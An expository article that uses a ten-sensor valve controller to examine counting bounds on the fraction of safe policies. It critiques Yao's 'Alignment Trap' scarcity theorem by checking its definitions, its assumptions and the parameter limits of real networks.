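# Counting bounds on the fraction of safe policies, and how they depend on the definition of safety

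## What a policy, a safe set and a counting bound are

A policy is a rule that a system could follow, and a counting bound is an upper limit on the fraction of possible policies that meet some definition of safety. To derive one, an analyst counts all the possible policies and the safe ones, then divides the second number by the first. Such bounds appear in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, where the fraction is sometimes so small that a safe system seems extremely unlikely. The same system can have a safe fraction close to zero or close to one, depending on what the analyst counts as a policy and what counts as safe.

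### Policies and policy classes

A policy is a rule that assigns an output to every input. In *The Alignment Trap*, a preprint that applies computational complexity theory to AI safety, Yao (2025) writes a policy as a function from a space of inputs to a space of outputs, and uses "policy space" for all the policies a given AI architecture can realise. A slightly wider term is policy class, which means whatever set of policies the analyst decides to count. It can include every conceivable rule, or only the rules that one particular machine can carry out. The policy class supplies the denominator of the fraction of safe policies, so the choice of class affects the fraction.

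Suppose a controller operates a valve on a storage tank. It reads ten sensors, each either on or off, and then either opens the valve or holds it shut. It has no memory and uses no randomness, so the same readings always produce the same output. An input is one complete set of readings, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible inputs. We can write a policy for this controller as a table of 1,024 rows, each pairing one input with an output, "open" or "hold".

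The policy is the table, so two systems with different wiring or different programs count as one policy if they implement the same table.

### The basic count

With two sensors instead of ten, there are few enough tables to count by hand. The possible readings are off-off, off-on, on-off and on-on, so each table has four rows. Each row can end in either "hold" or "open", whatever the other rows contain, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 tables. They include "always hold", "always open", "open if both sensors are on", "open if exactly one sensor is on" and "copy the first sensor and ignore the second".

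In general, an input of n bits can take N = 2^n values, because each extra bit doubles the number. Each of the N rows has two possible entries, independently of the other rows, so there are 2^N policies, or 2^(2^n). These policies are called Boolean functions of n variables, which take n yes/no values and return one yes/no value. *A001146* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) lists the first few counts, beginning with 2 for n = 0.

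| Sensors (n) | Inputs (N = 2^n) | Policies (2^N) | Fraction if exactly one policy is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 0.0625 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 0.0039 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 1.5 × 10^-5 |
| 5 | 32 | 4,294,967,296 | 2.3 × 10^-10 |
| 6 | 64 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 5.4 × 10^-20 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.8 × 10^308 | 5.6 × 10^-309 |

With k possible outputs, there are k^N policies. If its valve could also stand half open, the ten-sensor controller would have 3^1024 possible policies, about 3.7 × 10^488.

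An engineer could build any one of these 1.8 × 10^308 policies as a circuit, although nobody could build more than a tiny fraction of them. The University of Waterloo lecture notes *Boolean Circuits* describe a method that uses one AND gate for each row ending in "open". Each AND gate responds only to the set of readings in its row, and a single OR gate joins all the AND gates. The valve needs at most 1,025 of these gates, plus a few that invert a sensor's signal.

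### Exponential and double-exponential growth

The number of inputs grows exponentially, meaning that each new sensor multiplies it by the same factor, in this case two. The number of policies grows double-exponentially, meaning that its exponent itself grows exponentially, and each new sensor squares it. Going from ten sensors to eleven raises the number of inputs from 1,024 to 2,048 and the number of policies from a 309-digit number to a 617-digit one. With twenty sensors, the number of policies has 315,653 digits.

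Fractions can likewise shrink exponentially or double-exponentially. A fraction of 2^-n is exponentially small, and for ten sensors it is about one in a thousand. A double-exponentially small fraction is on the order of 2^(-c·2^n) for some constant c > 0. Its size depends heavily on c. For ten sensors, it is 5.6 × 10^-309 when c = 1 and 7.5 × 10^-155 when c = 1/2. Both count as double-exponentially small because adding one sensor squares the fraction.

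### The safe set and the safe fraction

The safe set consists of the policies in the class that meet the chosen definition of safety. The safe fraction is the size of this set divided by the size of the class. An upper bound on this fraction does not require exact counts, because overcounting the safe policies or undercounting the class can only raise the calculated fraction.

Yao defines safety through a harm function, which gives each output a number of zero or more. An output is safe if its harm is zero, and a policy is perfectly safe if its output is safe on every input. Suppose the tank holds a toxic gas and opening the valve always releases some of it. Opening then has positive harm and holding has none, so a perfectly safe policy must output "hold" in all 1,024 rows. Exactly one of the 2^1024 possible tables does this, so the safe fraction is 2^-1024, or about 5.6 × 10^-309.

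At a plant where opening the valve did no harm on most readings, the safe set would be larger, but the class of policies would be the same.

Numbers of this size are easier to handle through their exponents. A fraction of 2^(-B) corresponds to B bits, where B is the number of times one has to halve the whole class to get down to the safe part. Suppose the controller's table is filled in by flipping a fair coin for each row. If safety required only that the valve stay shut when all ten sensors are on, half of all tables would pass, so the requirement would amount to one bit. A rule that fixed three rows would let through one table in eight, which is three bits. "Always hold" requires all 1,024 flips to come up "hold", which is 1,024 bits. The table itself has the same length when written with one binary digit per row, and these 128 bytes fit in a single text message. Written as a decimal,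 the same fraction has 308 zeros after the point, which gives a very different impression of the requirement's size.

A safe fraction equals the probability of getting a safe policy only if every policy in the class is equally likely. This equal weighting is called the uniform count. Flipping a fair coin for each row produces it, because each of the 2^1024 tables then has the same chance of appearing. Engineers don't design valve controllers this way, and another way of choosing policies could give the same safe set a different probability.

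### Where the counting argument comes from

The method, usually called a counting argument, is much older than the worry about AI. Course notes from the University of Washington credit it to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. *The Synthesis of Two-Terminal Switching Circuits* (Shannon, 1949) studies how many relay contacts an engineer needs to build a circuit with a given behaviour. Relay contacts are switches that an electrical signal opens or closes. A network of contacts between two terminals either conducts or does not, depending on the state of the relays, so a network with n relays computes a Boolean function of n variables, which is the same kind of object as a policy for the valve.

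Shannon looked for the smallest number of contacts that would be enough for any function of n variables. The known values for one to four variables were 1, 4, 8 and 14, which for a time led to a guess that n^2 contacts might always be enough. Shannon proved that this guess was far too low by comparing the number of functions with the number of small networks.

There are 2^(2^n) Boolean functions of n variables. K or fewer branches can be joined between two terminals in fewer than (6K)^K ways. Each branch needs a contact from one of the n relays, and that contact either closes or opens when the relay operates, so there are 2n choices per branch and at most (2n)^K for the whole network. K contacts can therefore produce at most (6K)^K × (2n)^K = (12nK)^K functions. The actual number is smaller because many different networks compute the same function.

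Let K be 90 per cent of 2^n/n. The base-2 logarithm of the ceiling is K times log2(12nK). For this K, log2(12nK) is n plus a constant, so the product is 0.9·2^n plus terms that become negligible relative to 2^n as n grows. The base-2 logarithm of the number of all functions is 2^n. For large n, the fraction of functions that K contacts can compute is therefore at most 2 to a power close to -0.1·2^n, which is double-exponentially small. The same argument works for any other percentage below 100. Almost all functions of n variables therefore need nearly 2^n/n contacts or more, where "almost all" means that the fraction of exceptions goes to zero as n increases.

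The modern versions replace relay contacts with logic gates and reach much the same result. The University of Washington notes add an upper bound, showing that on the order of 2^n/n gates are enough for every function, so a typical function needs about as many gates as the hardest one. Lecture slides from Duke University state the result as a probability. They divide the number of small circuits by the number of functions to bound the chance that a function chosen uniformly at random has a small circuit.

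For the valve controller, Shannon's formula implies that circuits with fifty or fewer contacts can compute at most 6,000^50 functions of ten variables, or about 8 × 10^188. That is fewer than one in 10^119 of the 1.8 × 10^308 possible functions. "Always hold" is one of these rare functions, and it needs no contacts because a permanently broken (or permanently closed) circuit computes it. The safe policy is therefore rare under the uniform count, but so is every other simple policy, including "always open".

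Shannon acknowledged that his theorem proves hard functions are overwhelmingly common without proving that any particular function is hard. He compared the second task to proving that a given number is transcendental, meaning that it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Almost all numbers are transcendental, but proving it for a specific number can be very difficult. According to the University of Waterloo notes, nobody has explicitly identified a function that needs such large circuits. A count describes the class as a whole, so saying something about one member, such as the controller that an engineer has built, requires examining that member.

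### From circuits to safety

Writers on alignment have since applied the same kind of count to safety, counting safe policies instead of small circuits. The best-known result is Yao's theorem that the fraction of policies that are perfectly safe is at most 2^(-2^m), where m measures how flexible the system is.

Deriving or checking such a bound takes five steps. Each involves a choice, and the choices in the first four can change the valve's safe fraction from 5.6 × 10^-309 to nearly 1.

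1. Count the policies, which means settling what the inputs and outputs are and which rules belong to the class.
2. Define safety, and count the policies that satisfy the definition.
3. Set the tolerance: the largest rate of unsafe outputs, possibly zero, at which a policy still passes.
4. Choose a probability over the policies, whether the uniform count or some other weighting.
5. Decide what a small fraction implies about the difficulty of finding or building a safe system.

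## Counting the policies: the published bound and its denominator

Yao's scarcity theorem applies to systems flexible enough to produce every possible pattern of yes/no outputs on m inputs, a property Yao calls expressiveness and writes as EXP(m). According to the theorem, perfectly safe policies make up at most 2^(-2^m) of all the policies such a system could carry out. The proof relies on two counts and uses no facts about training, data or neural networks.

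### The proof

A system with EXP(m) can implement any Boolean function on m inputs, and Yao counts 2^(2^m) such functions. Yao assumes that exactly one of them is perfectly safe. Yao's example is the function that outputs 0 on every input, which for the valve means "always hold". The safe fraction is then 1/2^(2^m), or 2^(-2^m). Yao calculates this as 1 in 65,536 for m = 4, about 2.3 × 10^-10 for m = 5, and about 10^-308 for m = 10.

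The last of these matches the direct count for the ten-sensor valve, so the arithmetic is right at least for systems that can realise every table on their inputs and have only one safe table.

Yao assumes that exactly one policy is safe, so the numerator is 1. The denominator is harder to settle, because it depends on what m measures and on whether a real system could realise 2^(2^m) different policies.

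### Two versions in June 2025

Yao posted the preprint on 12 June 2025 and replaced it on 24 June. In the earlier version, Theorem 5.5 bounds the safe fraction outright, and the abstract lists this bound among the main results. One step of the proof, in the appendix, assumes that only one function is safe.

In the later version the result is Theorem 5.9, and Yao has moved the assumption into the theorem's statement. If a class can represent N distinct behaviours and only one of them is safe, the safe fraction is 1/N. Yao illustrates this with the Boolean case, where the fraction can be "as small as" 2^(-2^m).

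The theorem of 24 June makes a much weaker claim than the abstract of 12 June, which stated that safe policies are a double-exponentially small part of the policy space. The theorem amounts to saying that one item out of N is 1/N of the total, which is true of any collection of N items. Its significance depends on the condition that only one behaviour is safe, which Yao assumes without proving.

The new abstract omits the counting result and instead presents five "pillars of impossibility". The theorem now appears in the body of the paper, under the information-theoretic pillar. The abstract summarizes that pillar with a different claim, that safety rules contain more incompressible information than any feasible network can store.

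Both versions describe a formal verification in Lean 4 as "in progress". Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A finished Lean proof would add little confidence in the division, which nobody disputes, but to write one the author would have to define exactly what m counts. Lean would reject a proof that confused the number of yes/no patterns on m items with the number of yes/no functions of m bits.

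### What Yao and later authors build on it

Yao uses the theorem again in the second version to support a result about learning. The result uses PAC-Bayes, a branch of learning theory in which a learner starts with a probability distribution over policies, called the prior, and shifts it in response to data. The KL divergence measures the size of the shift, and Yao argues that a finite dataset allows only a finite shift. If safe policies have zero probability under the prior, no finite shift can give them positive probability, so the learner stays unsafe however much data it receives.

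To justify the zero, Yao cites the scarcity theorem and two results about the geometry of network weights. But the scarcity theorem's bound, 2^(-2^m), is not zero. Under the uniform count, the valve's one safe table starts with a probability of 2^-1024, and moving all the probability onto that table takes a KL divergence of 1,024 bits. Because this divergence is finite, the scarcity theorem cannot justify the zero. The learning result has to rest on Yao's separate claim that safe policies have measure zero, meaning that they take up no volume in the space of possible weights.

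Later authors have mostly used other parts of the paper. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues on philosophical grounds against fixing an AI system's values in advance, and the April 2026 version lists Yao among several researchers who reached similar conclusions in different ways. Spizzirri's summary of Yao's work leaves out the counting theorem. It repeats, as proved, the claim that the set of safe policies has measure zero. It also includes Yao's result that verifying safety is coNP-complete, which means that one unsafe input is enough to show that a policy is unsafe, but no known method can quickly confirm safety in every case.

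*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) also cites Yao for the verification result, in a list of computational limits on checking alignment. Großmann notes that these are worst-case results and do not imply that every restricted system or every alignment property is hard to verify.

The verification result does not depend on the count. Yao proves it by turning a logical formula into a policy that is safe exactly when the formula is true for every assignment of its variables. Anyone who could always check the policy quickly could also check the formula quickly, however many other safe policies the class contains. The measure-zero argument, which slightly changes a network's weights, does not use the count either. Citations of Yao's paper are therefore not in themselves evidence for the scarcity theorem.

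### Bits and points

There seems to be no published rebuttal of the counting theorem. But Yao's definitions are enough to test its denominator, and the first problem is with m.

The controller can open or hold on each of the valve's 1,024 possible readings, so any three readings allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patterns. On m readings there are 2^m patterns, and Yao defines EXP(m) as the ability to produce all of them. The larger number, 2^(2^m), instead counts all the tables for a device with m sensors, of which there are 256 when m = 3.

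The confusion probably comes from the word "input". For a circuit designer, an input is a wire that carries one bit, so a function of ten inputs reads ten bits. In learning theory, an input is usually one complete example, or point, and a class "shatters" a set of m points if it can label them in all 2^m ways. EXP(m) is a condition on inputs in the learning-theory sense.

Yao uses m in both senses within a few lines of the proof. Yao takes the inputs to be strings of k bits and requires m to be at most 2^k. This is the natural condition if m counts complete readings, because k bits have exactly 2^k possible readings. In the next sentence, Yao gives the number of functions as 2^(2^m), which is correct only if m counts bits.

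The difference is large even for small values of m:

| m | Functions if m counts bits | Fraction if one is safe | Patterns if m counts points | Fraction if one is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65,536 | 1.5 × 10^-5 | 16 | 0.0625 |
| 5 | 4.3 × 10^9 | 2.3 × 10^-10 | 32 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 1.8 × 10^308 | 5.6 × 10^-309 | 1,024 | 0.00098 |

Either of two simple changes would make the definition and the formula agree. One can keep the formula and redefine expressiveness as the ability to compute every function of m bits, or keep the definition and replace 2^(-2^m) with 2^(-m). Both give a fraction of 2^-1024 for the full set of valve tables, since ten bits make 1,024 points. Yao very likely had bits in mind, because the chart accompanying the theorem labels its horizontal axis "Capability (bits n)".

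The two repairs give different results when somebody estimates m by observing what a system can do. Suppose engineers find that a network can learn any yes/no labelling of a particular set of a million examples. The class then contains at least 2^1,000,000 policies. If it contained exactly that many and only one were safe, the safe fraction would be about 10^-301,030, which is exponentially small in m, not double-exponentially small. Putting m = 1,000,000 into Yao's formula gives 2^(2^1,000,000) policies, far more than the engineers' observations support.

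The meaning of m changes again elsewhere in the paper. In the verification proof, m is the number of variables in a logical formula, and so a number of bits. In a later proof, about whether a hidden flaw can survive alignment training, Yao uses m as a limit on the size of a policy's circuit. This limit grows polynomially with the number of input bits, which makes the class of policies far smaller.

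In a circuit with 20 input bits and at most 400 gates, each gate combines two signals in one of 16 ways. Each signal comes from one of the 20 inputs or 400 gates, so there are at most 16 × 420 × 420 choices per gate and fewer than 2^8,572 circuits in total. There are 2^1,048,576 Boolean functions of 20 bits, so nearly all of them lie outside this class. Shannon used the same reasoning to show that nearly all functions need large circuits. With m = 400, the formula in the scarcity theorem would give 2^(2^400) as the number of policies in a class that contains fewer than 2^8,572.

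### Patterns and policies

Settling on points does not fully repair the theorem, because EXP(m) constrains which patterns occur but not how many policies produce each one.

Suppose that only 24 of the valve's readings can occur, and that opening the valve is dangerous on four of them and harmless on the other twenty. There are 16 patterns of "open" and "hold" on the four dangerous readings, and only "hold" on all four is safe. Consider a class made up of two groups of policies. The first group contains every policy that holds the valve shut on the four dangerous readings, whatever it does on the other twenty, which makes 2^20 = 1,048,576 policies. The second group has 15 policies, one for each unsafe pattern, and these all hold the valve shut on the twenty harmless readings.

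Every pattern on the four dangerous readings occurs in this class, so a system that can realise the class has the expressiveness that Yao's proof requires on those readings. Only one of the 16 patterns is safe, but 1,048,576 of the 1,048,591 policies (99.999 per cent) are safe. This fraction is nearly 16 times the bound of 2^-4 and more than 65,000 times the published formula's bound of 2^(-2^4).

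A stricter version of EXP(4) requires the condition to hold for any four readings, including a mixture of dangerous and harmless ones. The 15 unsafe policies are too few for that, but a slightly larger example meets it. Let all 1,024 readings be possible again, with four of them dangerous. The class contains every table that holds on those four, together with every table that opens on at most four readings in total. For any four readings and any pattern of opening and holding on them, there is a table that follows the pattern and holds everywhere else. That table opens on at most four readings, so it belongs to the class, and the class therefore has EXP(4) in the strict sense.

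Fewer than 5 × 10^10 tables open on four readings or fewer, so the class has fewer than 5 × 10^10 unsafe policies. It has 2^1020 safe policies, or about 1.1 × 10^307, so the unsafe share is below one in 10^296. Even so, the system can still produce every unsafe pattern on any four readings.

Such classes can arise in ordinary engineering. Many industrial controllers have a hardware interlock, a physical device that keeps a valve shut in certain conditions whatever the software commands. Engineers can write a vast number of programs for such a controller, and nearly all of them lead to the same behavior on the dangerous readings because the interlock overrides them. A few maintenance settings that bypass the interlock would be enough to make all the unsafe patterns possible.

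If only one of the 2^m patterns is safe, EXP(m) implies that the class contains at least 2^m - 1 unsafe policies, because each unsafe pattern needs at least one policy to produce it. An upper bound on the safe fraction also requires a limit on the number of safe policies. Yao's stipulation provides this limit if it means that the class contains only one safe policy. If it means only that one pattern on the m inputs is safe, the number of safe policies is unlimited, and the safe fraction can be arbitrarily close to 1.

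The gap closes when the class consists of every possible table. The remaining rows can then take any values, so each pattern on m readings comes from the same number of tables. The share of tables with the safe pattern is therefore exactly 2^(-m). So the theorem needs a stronger assumption than the one Yao names. The system must be able to realise every function on its whole input space, or at least realise the patterns about equally often.

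### How many policies a network can realise

For a neural network of any practical size, that stronger assumption fails. A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers learned in training, and a computer stores each parameter in a fixed number of bits. P parameters of b bits each have 2^(Pb) possible settings. Each setting produces one policy, so for a fixed architecture the class has at most 2^(Pb) members. The true number is lower, because different settings often produce the same policy. For example, swapping two units in the same layer, along with their connections, changes the setting but not the policy.

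This limit already applies to a very small network for the valve, with ten inputs, one hidden layer of four units, and one output. The network has 40 weights into the hidden layer, 4 out of it, and 5 bias terms (constants added at each unit), making 49 parameters. At 16 bits each, they occupy 784 bits, while the full table needs 1,024. The network can therefore represent at most 2^784 of the 2^1024 tables, which is fewer than one in 10^72.

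The network can represent the policy "always hold", since setting every weight to zero and giving the output a suitable constant keeps the valve shut on all readings. If that is the only safe policy, the safe fraction of this network's class is at least 2^-784, or about 10^-236. Yao's published formula with m = 10 gives 5.6 × 10^-309, which is at least 72 orders of magnitude too low to be an upper bound, even under Yao's assumption about the safe set.

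Large language models reach the limit at short inputs. A model with 10^12 parameters of 16 bits each has 1.6 × 10^13 bits in total. It would need at least 2^n bits to realise every yes/no function of n input bits. Since 2^44 is about 1.76 × 10^13, the model cannot realise every yes/no function of 44 or more input bits.

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000, one token carries about 16.6 bits, so 43 bits is less than three tokens. Counting prompts gives the same result. A table with one yes/no entry for each of the 10^15 possible three-token prompts would need 10^15 bits, about 62 times as many as the model has. For prompts of a thousand tokens, the table would have 10^5000 entries.

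If a class contains a safe policy, its safe fraction is at least one divided by the size of the class. For a network, the fraction is therefore either zero or at least 2^(-Pb). When the input is longer than a few tokens, 2^(-2^n) is far smaller than 2^(-Pb), so the safe fraction could be that small only if the network had no safe setting at all. Almost any network does have one, because it can output 0 on every input, which is Yao's own example of a safe function.

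The fraction 2^(-Pb) is still small enough to support the theorem's point. For the trillion-parameter model it is 2^(-1.6 × 10^13), so a single safe policy in a class that size would be very rare under the uniform count. However, the exponent now grows in proportion to the number of parameters, and doubling the length of the input does not change it unless the network grows too. The exponent also depends on the number of parameters in Yao's separate estimate of the effort needed to find a safe network, which is about 2^1,000,000 samples for a network with a million parameters.

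The parameter limit also puts the counting theorem in conflict with the argument just before it, under the same pillar, in the second version. There, Yao argues that the rules of real-world safety are too long and too arbitrary for any feasible network to store alongside its other abilities. In the counting theorem, Yao assumes a system that can realise every function of its inputs, which includes the function that follows all the safety rules and does everything else well, however long the rules are. If the network is too small to store the rules, it is also too small to realise all 2^(2^m) functions, and the denominator must be smaller.

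## Counting the safe policies: one, or many

Yao's proof sets the numerator of the safe fraction to 1. Whether that is correct depends on the definition of safety, and most definitions an engineer might write for the valve allow far more than one safe policy. For a large family of definitions, a simple formula gives the number of safe policies, so there is no need to assume it.

### The product formula

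The formula applies when an analyst can check a policy one row at a time. Each input has a list of safe outputs, and a policy is safe if every row of its table contains an output from the list for that row's input.

With two sensors, suppose that opening the valve is dangerous only when both are on. That row must contain "hold" and the other three can contain either output, so there are 1 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 safe tables out of 16. Multiplying the safe share of each row gives the same fraction: 1/2 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1/2. If the class contains every possible table, the general rule is:

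safe fraction = product, over all inputs, of (safe outputs / available outputs)

Logarithms turn the product into a sum. Let B be the sum, over all inputs, of log2(available outputs / safe outputs). The safe fraction is then 2^(-B), so B is the number of bits of constraint. An input whose available outputs are all safe adds log2(1) = 0, so only critical inputs, meaning those with at least one unsafe output available, add to B. For a valve that can only open or hold, a critical input with one safe output adds one bit, so if every critical input has one safe output, B is the number of critical inputs.

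If some input has no safe output, one factor in the product is zero, so no policy is safe.

The formula fails when the class leaves out some tables, as it does for the controllers with interlocks. It also fails when a rule links different rows. Suppose switching on another sensor must never change the output from "open" to "hold". With two sensors, 6 of the 16 tables satisfy this rule. But for every row, some of these six tables output "open" and others output "hold", so counting the allowed outputs row by row would give a fraction of 1. Rules that allow a small error rate or concern sequences of outputs also link rows, so they need other methods.

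### The same count in circuit design

Chip designers count acceptable functions in the same way, for a different purpose. *SAT-Based Complete Don't-Care Computation for Network Optimization* (Mishchenko and Brayton, 2007) defines a "don't-care" as an input combination on which a circuit may output either 0 or 1. A designer can choose each of these outputs independently, so a specification with d don't-cares allows 2^d different functions. For the valve, the don't-cares are the readings on which both opening and holding are safe.

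Designers want this freedom because some acceptable functions need less hardware than others. On one benchmark circuit, Mishchenko and Brayton's program for exploiting don't-cares cut the number of literals (appearances of a variable in the circuit's formulas) from 2,976 to 1,741 without changing the final outputs.

Some don't-cares arise because the rest of the circuit never produces a particular combination of inputs, and others because the rest of the circuit blocks the output's effect. Both kinds can occur at the plant. If a low-level sensor and a high-level sensor can never be on together, a quarter of the valve's 1,024 readings never occur. If safety concerns only readings that can occur, "always hold" then constrains only 768 rows, and there are 2^256 safe tables, about 1.2 × 10^77, which all behave identically in practice. The first valve would likewise be free to open on a reading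 where a second valve further down the pipe was already shut.

That freedom depends on the second valve staying shut. Mishchenko and Brayton warn that a designer who works out the don't-cares for several parts of a circuit and then uses them independently can get wrong outputs. The same problem arises with two valves in series. If the second valve always stays shut, the first can follow any of its 2^1024 policies, and vice versa. Multiplying the two numbers would count every pair of policies as safe, but many pairs open both valves at once and release the gas.

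The correct count treats the two valves as one system with four outputs, three of which are safe. The safe fraction is 0.75^1024, or about 1.2 × 10^-128, which is 425 bits of constraint.

Circuit designers handle such cases with a Boolean relation, a list of the allowed combinations of outputs for each input. *A Recursive Paradigm to Solve Boolean Relations*, by Baneres, Cortadella and Kishinevsky, defines a set of compatible functions for each relation. This set is exactly the safe set of the product formula, with "allowed" in place of "safe", and it is empty if any input has no allowed output. The paper also shows that some relations cannot be expressed by marking each output bit separately as 0, 1 or don't-care, such as one where an input allows 00 and 11 but neither 01 nor 10.

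Suppose one valve feeds acid into a drain and another feeds alkali, and the drain is safe only if both are open or both are shut. Each valve can safely be in either position, depending on the other, so a bit-by-bit count excludes nothing and gives a safe fraction of 1. But only two of the four combined outputs are safe for each reading, so over 1,024 readings the fraction of safe policies is 2^-1024. The bit-by-bit figure is a valid upper bound but useless. An analyst has to list the complete outputs of a system before counting the safe ones.

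### One valve, six definitions

The table below applies the formula to the original valve, with ten sensors and two outputs. The class is always the same 2^1024 tables.

| Definition of safety | Critical inputs | Safe policies | Safe fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never open | 1,024 | 1 | 5.6 × 10^-309 |
| Never open when the pressure sensor is on | 512 | 1.3 × 10^154 | 7.5 × 10^-155 |
| Never open when the pressure and heat sensors are both on | 256 | 1.6 × 10^231 | 8.6 × 10^-78 |
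| Never open on ten listed readings | 10 | 1.8 × 10^305 | 0.00098 |
| Never open when all ten sensors are on | 1 | 9.0 × 10^307 | 0.5 |
| No output is unsafe | 0 | 1.8 × 10^308 | 1 |

A single short rule can make the fraction of safe policies double-exponentially small. "Never open when the pressure sensor is on" applies to half of all readings, so with n sensors it imposes 2^(n-1) bits of constraint. With twenty sensors, the same rule imposes 524,288 bits, and the fraction falls to about 10^-157,826.

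Adding conditions to the rule makes it longer but less restrictive. Each extra sensor that must be on for the rule to apply halves the number of critical inputs. If the valve must stay shut only when all ten sensors are on, the rule fixes one row and excludes only half of the policies. The fraction of safe policies is therefore a poor measure of how complicated the safety requirement is.

The double-exponential bound does not hold if there are too few critical inputs. If opening is dangerous on ten readings, and still only ten as engineers add sensors, the safe fraction stays at 2^-10, or about 0.001, even though the class of policies keeps growing. If the list of critical inputs grows with the square of the number of sensors, it has 100 inputs for ten sensors and 400 for twenty. The fraction then shrinks quickly, but its exponent grows only quadratically. For the fraction to take the form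 2^(-c·2^n), the number of critical inputs, B, has to grow in proportion to the total number of inputs.

A list of dangerous readings stays short only if new sensors help narrow down when opening is dangerous. Suppose the eleventh sensor reports whether the control-room light is on. Each of the ten critical readings then splits into two, and opening is dangerous whether the light is on or off. Ten irrelevant sensors would turn the ten critical readings into 10,240, and the fraction of safe policies would be double-exponentially small after all.

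This supports Yao's view for systems that read text. Anyone can add irrelevant words to a dangerous request, and the number of padded versions grows exponentially with the length of the text, so it would be hard to argue that such a system has only a short, fixed list of critical inputs.

### More than two outputs

Systems that read text usually write it too, and having many possible outputs can offset a large number of critical inputs. If the ten-sensor controller has 100 outputs, exactly one of which is unsafe on each reading, every input is still critical. But each row now has a safe share of 99/100, so the safe fraction is 0.99^1024, or about 3.4 × 10^-5. That is roughly 15 bits, compared with 1,024 for the two-output valve that must never open.

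The fraction still shrinks double-exponentially as the number of sensors grows, with a constant c of log2(100/99), about 0.0145. At twenty sensors, the fraction is about 10^-4577. As long as the number of outputs stays at 100, a small c only means that it takes more sensors for the fraction to become negligible.

The safe fraction may never collapse if the number of outputs grows along with the number of inputs. Suppose a controller's output has as many bits as its input, so that a controller with ten sensors has 1,024 possible outputs and one with twenty has 1,048,576. If one output is unsafe on each input, the safe fraction is (1 - 1/N)^N, where N is the number of possible inputs. This is about 0.37 for ten sensors and stays there as more are added, because the expression approaches 1/e. Making the outputs twice as long as the inputs raises the safe fraction at ten sensors to 0.999.

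So besides the number of critical inputs, an analyst has to know what share of the outputs is unsafe on each, and whether that share holds steady as the outputs get longer. For text, it might or might not. Most long strings of random words are harmless gibberish, but a dangerous answer can also be worded in a great many ways.

### Yao's definition of harm

In Yao's preprint, the harm function depends only on the output. If s of the K outputs have zero harm, each of the N rows can contain any of those s outputs, so there are s^N perfectly safe policies. With two outputs, either no policy is safe, one is, or all are. The proof's assumption of a single safe policy is correct when exactly one of the two outputs is harmful.

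The proof's assumption that only one policy is perfectly safe can fail when there is a third output. Suppose the valve's half-open position sends the gas through a filter that makes it harmless. Holding and half-opening are then both safe on every reading, so 2^1024 of the 3^1024 policies, or about 1.8 × 10^308, are perfectly safe by Yao's definition.

Yao could have corrected this by dropping the assumption of a single safe policy and still kept a bound of the same kind, with a different constant in the exponent. The safe fraction in the example is (2/3)^1024, or about 4.8 × 10^-181, and in general it is (s/K)^(2^n) for a class that contains every table. This fraction is double-exponentially small as long as a fixed share of the outputs is harmful.

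A more serious problem is that, under this definition, harm does not depend on the input. If opening the valve is harmful on one reading, it is harmful on all 1,024, so either every input is critical or none is. The definition cannot express an ordinary rule like "never open when the pressure sensor is on". It excludes cases with only a few critical inputs, where the safe fraction is large.

A harm function that ignores the input cannot take context into account, yet context matters elsewhere in the preprint. In the plain-language summary, Yao describes a safety rule that a system cannot learn as one that depends on "real-world context", and the opening argument is about the countless contexts in which a rule such as "avoid harm" applies.

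One repair to the definition is to describe outputs more fully, so that "open at high pressure" and "open at low pressure" count as different outputs with different harms. Another is to let the harm function take both the input and the output. Under either repair, the number of critical inputs becomes a fact about the plant that somebody has to find out before calculating the fraction of safe policies.

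The definition also leaves open how much harm makes a policy unsafe. The scarcity theorem requires zero harm on every input. But in an appendix on verification, Yao calls a policy safe if it is never catastrophic, meaning its harm never exceeds a critical threshold. Suppose a controller has 1,024 inputs and 100 possible outputs, and on every input 60 outputs are harmless, 39 do minor damage and one is catastrophic. The fraction of policies that never do any harm is 0.6^1024, about 6.7 × 10^-228. The fraction that never cause a catastrophe is 0.99^1024, about 3.4 × 10^-5, which is larger by about 223 orders of magnitude.

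In the caption to the chart of the safe fraction, Yao writes that the number of safe policies may grow, but "much slower" than the number of all policies. This is true under the pressure-sensor rule, where the number of safe policies is the square root of the total. It is false for a fixed list of ten critical readings, where the number of safe policies is always the total divided by 1,024 and therefore grows at the same rate as the total.

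### When several people define safety

Yao's separate reason to expect a small safe set is that many people have a say in what counts as unsafe. Each stakeholder forbids some behaviours, and a system is safe only if it avoids everything that anyone forbids. Yao argues that the combined list can cover every behaviour even if each person's list is short, and that a single new stakeholder can make a previously safe system unsafe.

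The first part of the argument is sound. Combining lists of forbidden outputs never removes an output from them, so the safe set shrinks or stays the same with each new stakeholder. How much it shrinks depends on how much the lists overlap. The table shows the ten-sensor controller with 100 outputs, where each stakeholder forbids one output on every reading.

| Stakeholders | Safe fraction if each forbids a different output | Safe fraction if all forbid the same output |
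|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 × 10^-5 | 3.4 × 10^-5 |
| 2 | 1.0 × 10^-9 | 3.4 × 10^-5 |
| 10 | 1.4 × 10^-47 | 3.4 × 10^-5 |
| 50 | 5.6 × 10^-309 | 3.4 × 10^-5 |
| 99 | 10^-2048 | 3.4 × 10^-5 |
| 100 | 0 | 3.4 × 10^-5 |

Ten stakeholders who disagree completely reduce the fraction to about 10^-47. If they all object to the same thing, the fraction is the same as with one stakeholder. The fraction also depends on how much each stakeholder forbids. If each of the ten forbids only one output on one reading, and each chooses a different reading, the safe fraction is 0.99^10, or about 0.90.

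Yao claims only that the combined list *can* cover everything. Getting a number from this claim would require measuring how much real people's objections overlap, and the theorem includes no such measurement.

Outright conflict between stakeholders is a different problem from a long combined list, and two stakeholders are enough to cause it. Suppose the plant's neighbours forbid opening the valve because the gas is toxic, and its pressure engineer forbids keeping it shut when the pressure sensor is on because the tank might burst. No output satisfies both on the 512 readings where the sensor is on, so the safe set is empty.

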